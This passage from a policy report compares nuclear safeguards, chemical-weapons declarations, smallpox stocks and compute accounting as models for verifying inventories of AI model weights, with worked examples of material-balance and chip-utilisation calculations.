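After the initial checks, routine inspectors normally visit only agreed measuring points and look at the records. This works well for detecting material disappearing from a declared plant, but it is unlikely to reveal an undeclared building. If the IAEA considers the country's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection elsewhere. It must first consult the country and get its agreement to the extra access, although the IAEA's Board can demand action that is essential and urgent.

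### Balancing the plutonium

Inspectors look for losses by comparing the stock that the records predict with the stock that staff actually find. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), according to the definitions in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), which reprints the main texts:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Nobody can measure tonnes of plutonium exactly, especially when much of it is dissolved in acid or stuck inside pipes. The table shows one year at a hypothetical plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

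| Entry | Plutonium | Measurement error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 0.5%, or 2.5 kg |
| Additions | 6,000 kg | 0.5%, or 30 kg |
| Removals | 5,900 kg | 0.3%, or 17.7 kg |
| Closing stock | 594 kg | 0.5%, or 3 kg |

The records predict a closing stock of 600 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. If the four errors are independent, the standard deviation of the MUF is

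√(2.5² + 30² + 17.7² + 3²) ≈ 35 kg.

A gap of 6 kg would therefore be unremarkable at an honest plant. But the IAEA sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, at only 8 kg. If inspectors raised the alarm whenever the material unaccounted for exceeded 58 kg, an honest plant would set it off by chance in one year out of 20. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 8%. A thief would have to take about 115 kg, or more than 14 significant quantities, for the chance to reach 95%.

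The method works much better at small plants. At a plant that handled 100 kg a year and measured it equally well, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious.

Nuclear inventories have had large gaps. Figures made public in 2005 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in Britain, which the government attributed to accounting rather than real loss. The historical gap for plutonium in the United States is 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities, most of which probably went into waste and the environment. In 1969, staff at an American plant flushed out the vessels and drains in search of more than 40 kg of missing material and recovered less than a tenth of it.

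A thief can also hide a theft within the measurement uncertainty. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) and lists it with other ways to conceal a theft, such as using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another site for the day of an inspection. Inspectors therefore seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody has touched the material since they last measured it. This unbroken record is called continuity of knowledge. If the cameras fail, or a country shuts inspectors out for several months, the old measurements no longer show what is in the store, and inspectors can remeasure only the material they can find.

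### Material that never entered the accounts

A plant's accounts can balance while a secret reactor makes plutonium elsewhere in the country. For about 20 years the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and it did not uncover a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq until 1991, even though Iraq already had a safeguards agreement.

North Korea concluded its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1992, six years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material and asked to check more facilities, but North Korea refused. In 1993 the IAEA reported that North Korea was breaking the agreement and that inspectors could not confirm its nuclear material was being used only for peaceful purposes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty that year, suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have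 taken effect, and left the IAEA in 1994. Inspectors had good reason to doubt the declaration, but without access they could not identify what was missing from it.

In 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared work on nuclear fuel, and in 2011 it found Syria in breach over an undeclared reactor for making plutonium. These cases show that inspectors can discover omissions, sometimes years late. The share of omissions they discover is unknown, because nobody knows how many they have missed.

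The IAEA concluded from its experience in Iraq and North Korea that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that countries can add to their safeguards agreements. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had an additional protocol in force.

Under the protocol, a country has 180 days to file a much wider declaration, which it updates by 15 May each year. It has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, the capacity of its uranium mines, its official fuel research, including work that involves no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter. A government that wants to hide an enrichment plant now also has to keep the evidence from its mines, researchers and suppliers consistent with its false declaration.

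Inspectors also gained more access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples at other locations they choose, looking for traces of nuclear work in dust, soil or water. If the country can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to help them at a neighbouring location or in some other way.

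The protocol also protects the country under inspection. According to the text reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book, the IAEA must not check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it usually has to let the country explain an inconsistency before requesting access. The country can request managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can resolve their question. An AI agreement would need similar rules, since companies would be unlikely to open their research laboratories without them.

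If the IAEA finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a country with both agreements, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance.

### Estimating what a country made in the past

A first declaration is harder to check than later changes, because the country made the material before any inspector arrived. Nuclear archaeology is the attempt to estimate past production from the physical traces it left.

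It works particularly well in reactors built with graphite. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium atoms absorb neutrons, and the same neutrons pass through the graphite blocks around the fuel. These blocks usually stay in place for the reactor's whole life, and they contain tiny impurities. Some impurities come in two isotopes, or varieties of the same element, of which only one readily absorbs neutrons. The ratio of that isotope to the other falls according to

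R / R₀ = e^(−σΦ),

where R₀ is the natural ratio, σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre.

Suppose the ratio has fallen by half and σ is 4 × 10⁻²² cm². Then Φ is about 1.73 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre. If a computer model of the reactor estimates 100 kg of plutonium for every 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre, the reactor has made about 173 kg. A country that declared 150 kg would have to explain a gap of about 23 kg, or nearly three significant quantities. If the estimate has a standard error of 5%, or about 9 kg, the gap is 2.7 standard deviations, which is enough to justify close questioning. The graphite wouldn't show where the missing plutonium went, though, and a country could destroy the blocks before inspectors came.

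Samples of the plutonium itself can show when somebody separated it from used fuel. Separation removes an element called americium, which builds up again as one isotope, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After t years,

americium-241 / remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If a country said it had separated plutonium only once, and clean samples gave three different ages, inspectors would know that the history was false. They still wouldn't know how much plutonium each separation had produced.

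South Africa began dismantling six nuclear weapons in 1990. When a country gives up its weapons, inspectors need to know whether the material it declares is everything it ever produced. For highly enriched uranium, the waste from the enrichment plant provides one check. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, which makes up about 0.711% of natural uranium, and leaves a large pile of depleted uranium behind. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so inspectors can calculate the product, P, from the mass of waste, W:

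P = W × (0.711 − w) / (p − 0.711),

where w and p are the percentages of uranium-235 in the waste and the product. With 100 tonnes of waste at 0.30% and a product at 90%, the plant must have made about 460 kg. If the waste is really at 0.31%, the answer is 449 kg, so small errors matter. Daily operating records can narrow the estimate, provided that the operator kept them and didn't falsify them.

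### Why the balance fails for copies

All these calculations assume that matter is conserved. The IAEA text lists only four ways for a stock of nuclear material to grow: imports, deliveries from elsewhere in the country, production in a reactor, and the return of previously exempt material. Nuclear material can't be copied, so anything that arrives in one place must have left another or been produced from something else.

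The next table compares two thefts. One thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from the plant. The other copies K-01, the invented base model from the earlier ledger, onto a private drive and leaves the original in place. We assume that all measurements and counts are perfect, and that the company recorded every authorised copy and deletion during the year.

| Entry | Plutonium | Copies of K-01 |
|---|---|---|
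| Opening stock | 500 kg | 10 |
| Recorded additions | 6,000 kg | 40 |
| Recorded removals | 5,900 kg | 38 |
| Expected closing stock | 600 kg | 12 |
| Closing stock found | 592 kg | 12 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |

More careful counting wouldn't help. Let B, A, R and E stand for the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock in the company's records. If somebody has made h secret copies during the year and still has them, the true additions are A + h and the true closing stock is E + h. The balance is then

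B + (A + h) − R − (E + h) = B + A − R − E.

Comparing recorded stock with counted stock does not reveal secret copies of model weights, however many there are, because they are missing from both figures. In this respect a secret copy is more like plutonium from an undeclared reactor than plutonium stolen from a declared plant, which would leave a shortfall. But a reactor needs fuel, cooling and trained staff, while someone with access to a model can copy it to a drive in an afternoon.

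Transfers and deletions cause similar problems. Responsibility for exported plutonium passes to the importer, but a company that sends K-01 abroad can keep the original. The IAEA also warns that a country may hide material by overstating how much it has shipped or discarded. Inspectors can check a claim about discarded nuclear material by measuring the waste, but a deleted file leaves nothing to measure.

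Exempting model weights for military use would be especially risky. A country can take nuclear material out of safeguards for permitted military purposes such as submarine propulsion, and safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. If a defence ministry borrowed a model on these terms, it could keep a copy after returning the file.

Producing nuclear material and training a model both leave traces, and records of chip use may allow a verifier to reconstruct past training runs. Copying the finished weights leaves much less evidence, perhaps one line in a log that the owner controls. An inspector cannot tell from one copy how many others exist, because all the copies are identical. A copy also contains nothing like the americium that builds up in plutonium and indicates its age, and a file's timestamp is easy to change.

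Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for model weights. Inspectors may still find uranium particles in a building that staff have had two hours to clean, but the owner of an encrypted model can make the file unreadable in a second by deleting the key from the computer and keeping a copy elsewhere.

Measuring the closing stock is the only part of the balance that works better for weights than for plutonium, at least on disks inspectors can read. They can identify every exact copy by its hash, so the count is exactly 12, with no measurement error. Most of the uncertainty at the plutonium plant comes from measuring material in known places, whereas for weights it comes from places nobody has searched, and there is no obvious way to quantify it.

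The tolerable loss is also far smaller for weights than for plutonium. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as eight kilograms, while the equivalent for weights is a single copy. The IAEA plans its inspections partly around how long a country would need to turn material into bomb components, which it estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. Someone with suitable chips could run a copied model the same day, so an account that arrived a month later would do little to prevent harm.

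A company could get some of the benefits of nuclear accounting by keeping its weights in a closed room and metering all the data that leaves, much as material is measured at the exit of a nuclear plant. If the outgoing connection carried no more than 100 GB a day, sending out a 2 TB model would take at least 20 days, or five days for a version compressed to 0.5 TB. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out drives, and metering would not detect copies that left before the company closed the room. The arrangement would therefore be more useful for keeping an inventory complete than for checking whether the baseline was complete.

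### What state evaluation could add

The IAEA once judged each plant separately, but its analysts now compare everything they know about a country and look for contradictions, a process it calls state evaluation. The IAEA (2014) still insisted that checking material accounts in the field would stay at the core of safeguards. An AI verifier couldn't depend on accounts of copies in the same way, so it would have to rely more on other sources of information.

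Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation and looked for an AI version of each. The tools draw on three streams of information: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news and tips from other governments. Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI", and rates each tool by how hard it would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Three of them show the range:

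| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, social media posts and chip shipments | High feasibility |
| Voluntary reports by countries | Voluntary reports by developers on computing use, incidents, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

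The database is the most promising of these for finding omissions. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Software predicts how relevant each one is, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. If an engineer's conference talk mentioned a model missing from the company's declaration, the verifier could ask about that model specifically. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete, and a company hiding a model would presumably keep it out of talks and papers.

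Voluntary reports would help mostly with honest developers. They could still explain harmless inconsistencies, leaving a verifier more time to investigate the others.

The third tool is the closest to an inventory of weights, but Krawec applies it to chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Its rating is low because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Hardware is a sensible choice, because material balance accounting works for chips but not for weights. A list of storage units wouldn't show which models were on them, though, so it could support a declaration of weights but not replace one.

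Krawec recommends that a future AI verifier compare open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks, as the IAEA does with its three streams. If each had an independent 30% chance of revealing an undeclared model, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Those odds might be realistic for a model that hundreds of people had trained and used. For a spare copy on a drive in a safe, each chance could be 1% or less, which would make the combined chance less than 3%.

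## What chemical weapons and virus stock declarations missed

A country can keep accounts of its plutonium because only a few sites handle it. Chemicals are harder to track because ordinary factories use some ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents to make inks, plastics and pesticides. Models are also hard to classify, since one that helps a bank find weaknesses in its network could help a criminal break in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, addresses the problem for chemicals with lists of chemicals and a broad definition of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives countries' declarations and sends inspectors to check them.

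### Lists of chemicals and the definition behind them

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare the quantities and locations of its chemical weapons within 30 days of the convention taking effect there. It must also declare every plant it has used to produce them since the start of 1946, including those that have closed. An AI agreement could similarly require parties to declare large models they trained and later deleted. Verifiers could then compare this history with other records, even where no weights remained.

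Civilian industry makes separate declarations. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, and the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that riskier chemicals face stricter checks.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount above which a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few other uses | Sarin | Almost any amount; some laboratories may make up to 100 g |
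| Schedule 2: chemicals with some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

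Firms also generally don't have to declare a mixture if a Schedule 3 chemical makes up 30% of it or less. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, notes that plants with scheduled chemicals report every year on what they did and what they plan to do. Plants that make only unlisted chemicals file once and then report changes.

A list can't include a poison that nobody has yet thought of using, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has a general purpose criterion. Under this rule, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is developed, produced, stockpiled or used for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research.

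In 2026, the OPCW applied the rule to epibatidine, a toxin that isn't on any schedule. That February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced their conclusion that it had been used to poison Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Epibatidine comes from a frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), it is more toxic than VX, a nerve agent on Schedule 1. The director-general replied to the five governments that using any toxic chemical this way makes it a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or synthetic.

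The definition makes a secret stock of epibatidine illegal and requires a state that has one to declare it, but it doesn't help anyone find the stock. A laboratory making a few grams would be far below the thresholds for unlisted chemicals, so it wouldn't have to file yearly returns or undergo routine inspections. Inspectors use the lists to decide where to go, and the definition mostly matters once somebody has found something.

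A comparable rule for models would also have two parts. The first would require companies to file regular returns on every model above a computing threshold or a score on an agreed test. The second would cover any weights, whatever their size or origin, made or kept for a purpose the agreement prohibits, such as attacking power grids. The small student model trained on bought transcripts escaped all the distillation rules considered earlier, but its owner would have to declare it under the second part if they had trained it for such attacks.

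Intent would be harder to prove for a model than for a chemical. The convention allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A painkiller researcher might need a few milligrams of epibatidine, so 50 kg would require an explanation. The number of copies of a model is much weaker evidence, because an attacker needs only one, while the invented company in the earlier ledger has 500 server copies of its chat model for ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to look for other evidence, such as training data made up of successful break-ins, or software that gives the model a list of targets.

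Drafters could avoid the question of intent by defining prohibited models according to what they can do. Inspectors could test for that, but the definition would also cover general models that people mostly use for lawful work. It would probably be better to require parties to list models with dangerous abilities, and to ban only those that somebody has adapted or kept for a prohibited purpose.

### Comparing exports with imports

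States also report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with each other, so the OPCW can compare the two sides' figures. In an example from OPCW (2022), one state declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another, which declares importing only 20. The other 35 tonnes might have gone to a secret weapons plant, or they might be in the warehouse of an importer who didn't know they had to be reported.

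Declarations don't match for most of the larger chemical transfers between states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* cites OPCW figures for 2019, when states declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. Of the 817 above the declaration thresholds, 581, or 71%, showed discrepancies, and 92 states were involved. The rates in earlier years were similar.

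Declared exports and imports can differ for many innocent reasons. A ship can leave in December and arrive in January, which puts the export and the import in different years. One country may report the weight of a whole mixture and the other only the weight of the listed chemical in it.

With so many innocent mismatches, one caused by an illicit transfer is hard to spot. If five of the 817 transfers had gone to a secret programme and all five had produced mismatches, an inspector who investigated one of the 581 mismatches at random would have less than a 1% chance of picking one of the five.

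Model weights would produce fewer false alarms than chemicals. If the sender and the receiver computed the hash in the same way, their entries for the same weights would be identical, whereas tonnages can differ through rounding. But customs officers normally make their own record of a drum of chemicals when it passes through a port, while a company can send a model abroad over a network without any official noticing. If neither company reports the transfer, the two national declarations will agree but both will be incomplete. Comparing declarations would therefore be most useful for catching clerical errors and transfers that only one side wanted to hide.

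Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using customs data to track AI chips. If a country suddenly imported far more chips than its declared data centres needed, that would suggest an undeclared data centre. They note that a country could evade this check by making its own chips or using older ones.

### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

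In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also set up an inspection team, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check the declaration. Iraq listed chemical weapons and missiles but said it had no biological weapons. On 15 August, in Resolution 707, the Council condemned Iraq for violating its obligations and demanded that it provide "full, final and complete disclosure" of all its programmes, give inspectors unrestricted access, and stop trying to conceal, remove or destroy its weapons.

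By then Iraq had secretly started destroying weapons it had left out of its declaration. In March 1992 it admitted it had held undeclared missiles and chemical munitions, and said it had destroyed most of them the previous summer, with no inspectors present.

Trade records helped expose the biological programme. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but hospitals needed only a small fraction of that amount. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, though it still denied putting them in weapons.

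More came out after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials expected him to talk to UNSCOM's inspectors, so they took the inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages about the programmes, and claimed that Kamel had hidden them. Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

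Iraq submitted several more declarations under the "full, final and complete" title, and inspectors kept finding gaps in them. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq had declared using about 19,500, so up to 6,500 bombs might still have existed. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and did not give it to the UN until late 2002.

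In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it said it had destroyed its remaining weapons years earlier. The inspectors had good reasons to be suspicious, but Iraq no longer had the stockpiles they were looking for. It had few records to prove that it had destroyed them. In early 2003 workers dug up pieces of old bombs so that inspectors could count them, but nobody could work out how much anthrax Iraq had dumped in the ground in 1991.

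The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, citing, among other reasons, the weapons that Iraq had not accounted for. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country and found only scattered old munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Kamel had told UN inspectors in 1995 that the weapons were gone. The inspectors had used his defection to learn what Iraq had hidden, but they couldn't confirm this part of his account.

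A company could put its government in Iraq's position by deleting an embarrassing model shortly before the baseline declaration. The company's job log would still record a large training run, and nobody could prove that no copy had survived. An AI agreement should therefore require parties to keep every model above the threshold from the day of signature until they have declared it. Witnesses to a later deletion still couldn't rule out a hidden copy, but the verifier would know which model the party claimed to have deleted, and when.

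### What inspectors found in Syria after 2024

Syria still had undeclared chemical weapons when its government fell. It had joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin reportedly killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. According to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined to avert threatened air strikes and claimed to have chemical weapons at 26 locations.

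OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed. This shows only that Syria gave up what it had declared.

OPCW specialists have been looking for what Syria's declaration left out since 2014. They identified 26 unresolved issues and had settled only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or that inspectors had been unable to verify. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that President Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had and resolve the remaining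 issues. Syria did neither, and the other members suspended some of its rights in 2021. Inspectors had known for years that the declaration was unreliable, but they couldn't locate the missing weapons.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW visit undeclared sites and interview people who had worked on the programme. The evidence came from several directions:

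- In August 2025, weapons experts from the Assad period told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo.
- That month, inspectors took samples from decaying barrels buried in the ground, which contained a chemical warfare agent. Further samples from the barrels in January 2026 contained another.
- Also in January, the government handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents.
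- In May 2026, a team visiting undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages.

Some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Syria*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, credited the discovery to the new government's help with access and documents. Russia's delegate to the Security Council was sceptical and questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

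Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration. The Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW verified their destruction in August, the first it had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November an OPCW team found what it believes is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the destruction of the bombs and the restoration of Syria's rights, but adds that much remains to be done. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that later in November Syria asked for a timetable to complete the inspections and destruction.

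Nobody yet knows how much Syria left out of its 2013 declaration. The OPCW has information on more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20, and thought that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. If the same proportion held across 100 locations, Syria should have declared about 20 of them, and the 26 it did declare in 2013 would be a little over half of the total. The figure of 20 is very rough. Inspectors probably visited the most suspicious places first, which would make it too high, but they were still studying some of the sites, which could make it too low.

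Syria's government wanted to cooperate but lost control of the 75 cylinders near Aleppo, evidence that the OPCW had known about for months. The OPCW had advised the government to keep the cylinders where they were, but they were gone when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026. Officials said the next day that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw parts there that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

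If a government that had hidden frontier models fell from power, its successor could help inspectors in the same way, with interviews, documents and access to buildings. The weights would be less likely to survive than bombs, because one administrator could erase a model in minutes and leave with a copy, while moving dozens of bombs takes trucks and several people.

### Smallpox and stocks that can grow

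A virus sample is more like a file of weights than a bomb is, because a laboratory can grow any number of new samples from it and keep the original. Smallpox is the best example of governments trying to list and reduce such a stock.

The World Health Organization (WHO) began asking governments and laboratories whether they held smallpox virus in the 1970s, as its campaign against the disease neared success. More than 70 laboratories reported that they did. The WHO urged them to destroy it or send it to one of a few approved centres. Some researchers wanted to keep theirs, but the risk of doing so became harder to dismiss in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in an outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham. By 1984 only two approved collections were left, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to a laboratory in Siberia.

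An agreement could ask some holders of model weights to delete their copies or return them to an approved site. A university that once received a model for research, or a bank that no longer uses its own variant, may have little reason to keep the files if it can use the model through the developer's online service.

The WHO had no power to search the world's freezers, however, so it relied on what laboratories and governments reported. A laboratory that had forgotten a box of vials would have replied in good faith that it had none, and a government hiding a weapons programme would have replied the same way. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the tonne for military use. If he was right, the WHO knew about the research collection in Moscow but not about a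 far larger stock in the same country.

Counting vials of virus would not have helped much, because a technician could take a little material from a listed vial, grow a new batch and put the vial back without changing the count. Secretly copying a model also leaves the inventory unchanged. A single hidden vial is enough to regrow the whole stock, just as one surviving copy of a model is enough to replace all the others.

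Growing a virus is much harder than copying model weights, though. It takes living cells, a secure laboratory, trained staff and at least several days, and a mistake can infect the people doing it. Samples also have to stay cold to remain usable for long, and somebody has to carry them from one place to another. Inspectors therefore have more people to interview and more equipment to look for than they would with model weights.

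A virus can also change slightly as it multiplies. Scientists can compare the genomes of two samples and sometimes tell how closely they are related, which may show where a hidden stock came from. Exact copies of a model don't have these differences.

In one respect, destroying a model could be more final than destroying a virus. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, and its roughly 186,000 letters fit in a text file smaller than most photographs. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Destroying the last vials of smallpox therefore wouldn't rule out someone making the virus again. An unpublished model has no similarly short set of instructions for recreating it. If every copy were gone, its owner would have to repeat the training.

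## Checking the inventory against records of computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips for months, and the owners usually keep track of what the chips are doing. If a verifier could check all the work done on large clusters, a big block that nobody could explain would suggest that somebody had trained a model and left it off the inventory. This method, compute accounting, is the main substitute that researchers have proposed for the physical traces that nuclear inspectors look for.

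### Four checks on the use of chips

The most detailed version is the one Baker and colleagues published as a RAND working paper in July 2025. Anyone who owned or used large clusters would declare both the clusters and the work done on them. The declaration of a training run would include the finished weights, the data and the code, which the verifier would examine only inside protected computers. Each new large model would therefore enter the records together with the run that made it. The verifier would then have four things to check:

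| Check | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Declared uses are true | A company reports one training run but carries out another |
| Declared uses are permitted | A company openly declares a run that lacked a required approval |
| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | A company trains an extra model between two declared runs |
| No large clusters are hidden | A ministry trains a model on chips that nobody registered |

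If all four hold, no party can have broken the rules on the scale the framework covers, which is thousands of high-end chips used for several months. Two thousand chips of the kind in the example below would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, so the framework covers frontier models but not most others.

A party that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to pass. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false descriptions of declared runs, 80% of undeclared runs on known clusters and 30% of hidden clusters. A party that knew this would hide a cluster, and inspectors would catch it only 30% of the time. Better meters in the known data centres could raise the 80% to 99% without changing that result. Baker and colleagues add that a party could also split a violation across several checks, for example by doing part of the work on a hidden cluster and part on a declared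 one. They suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

Hidden clusters may well be the weak point of this check. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few firms make the chips, while secret data centres can be hard to spot and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. The chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues follows the same logic. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They admit that chips sold before the agreement would be a challenge, since someone would have to trace them afterwards.

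Training uses chips, data, algorithms, electricity and skilled people, and chips are the most practical of these for an inspector to account for. High-end AI chips have few uses outside AI and fill large buildings. Data and algorithms fit on a drive, just as weights do, and electricity has so many other uses that an inspector would have to examine a lot of unrelated industry. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also prefer chips to data and algorithms, arguing that controls on a physical object are easier to verify.

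### Accounting for one cluster

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company gets only 40% of that speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. In 90 days, or 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds, the cluster performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company's declared runs add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves about 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits new training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs to 10²³ FLOP, so the remainder is enough for six runs at the first limit or about sixty at the second. It is also nearly enough to train from scratch one of the 70-billion-parameter models in the distillation example.

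The company may have spent the unexplained computing time on legitimate work, such as answering customers, running experiments that failed or simulating the weather for a client. To have this work counted, it would need records that a verifier could test. For customer service, Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing them, so the main objection to keeping them is privacy. Work unrelated to AI would need a separate test, unless the company moved it to ordinary processors.

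The bigger difficulty is that the 40% is an estimate. The next table shows what happens if it is wrong by a tenth in either direction.

| Actual utilisation | Total FLOP | Unexplained FLOP | Runs of 10²⁴ that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 44% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

A 10% error equals 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or half the remainder. Even if the company explained all 6.1 × 10²⁴, the error could hide three runs of 10²⁴. To notice a single run of that size, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about 3%, and for a run of 10²³, to within 0.3%. An outside verifier seems unlikely to achieve such precision. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They also mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the cluster's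 speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. On the example cluster, a 1% change equals three runs of 10²³.

If the same mistake affects every cluster, the errors add up. A country with ten clusters like this one would have a margin of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days, enough to train a frontier model, though it would still have to divide the training among ten sites without anyone noticing.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to improve the estimate. The simplest is to count the hours for which chips were active and ask how many of them the declared work needed:

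chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (top speed per hour × utilisation).

The cluster was active for 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared runs account for 17.4 million, which leaves 4.2 million. A cautious verifier might suspect that the company ran its declared work more efficiently than it admits, and assume 50% utilisation instead. The declared runs would then account for only 13.9 million chip-hours, and even an honest company would have to explain the remaining 7.7 million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could offer such a company technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, which would also cut its costs.

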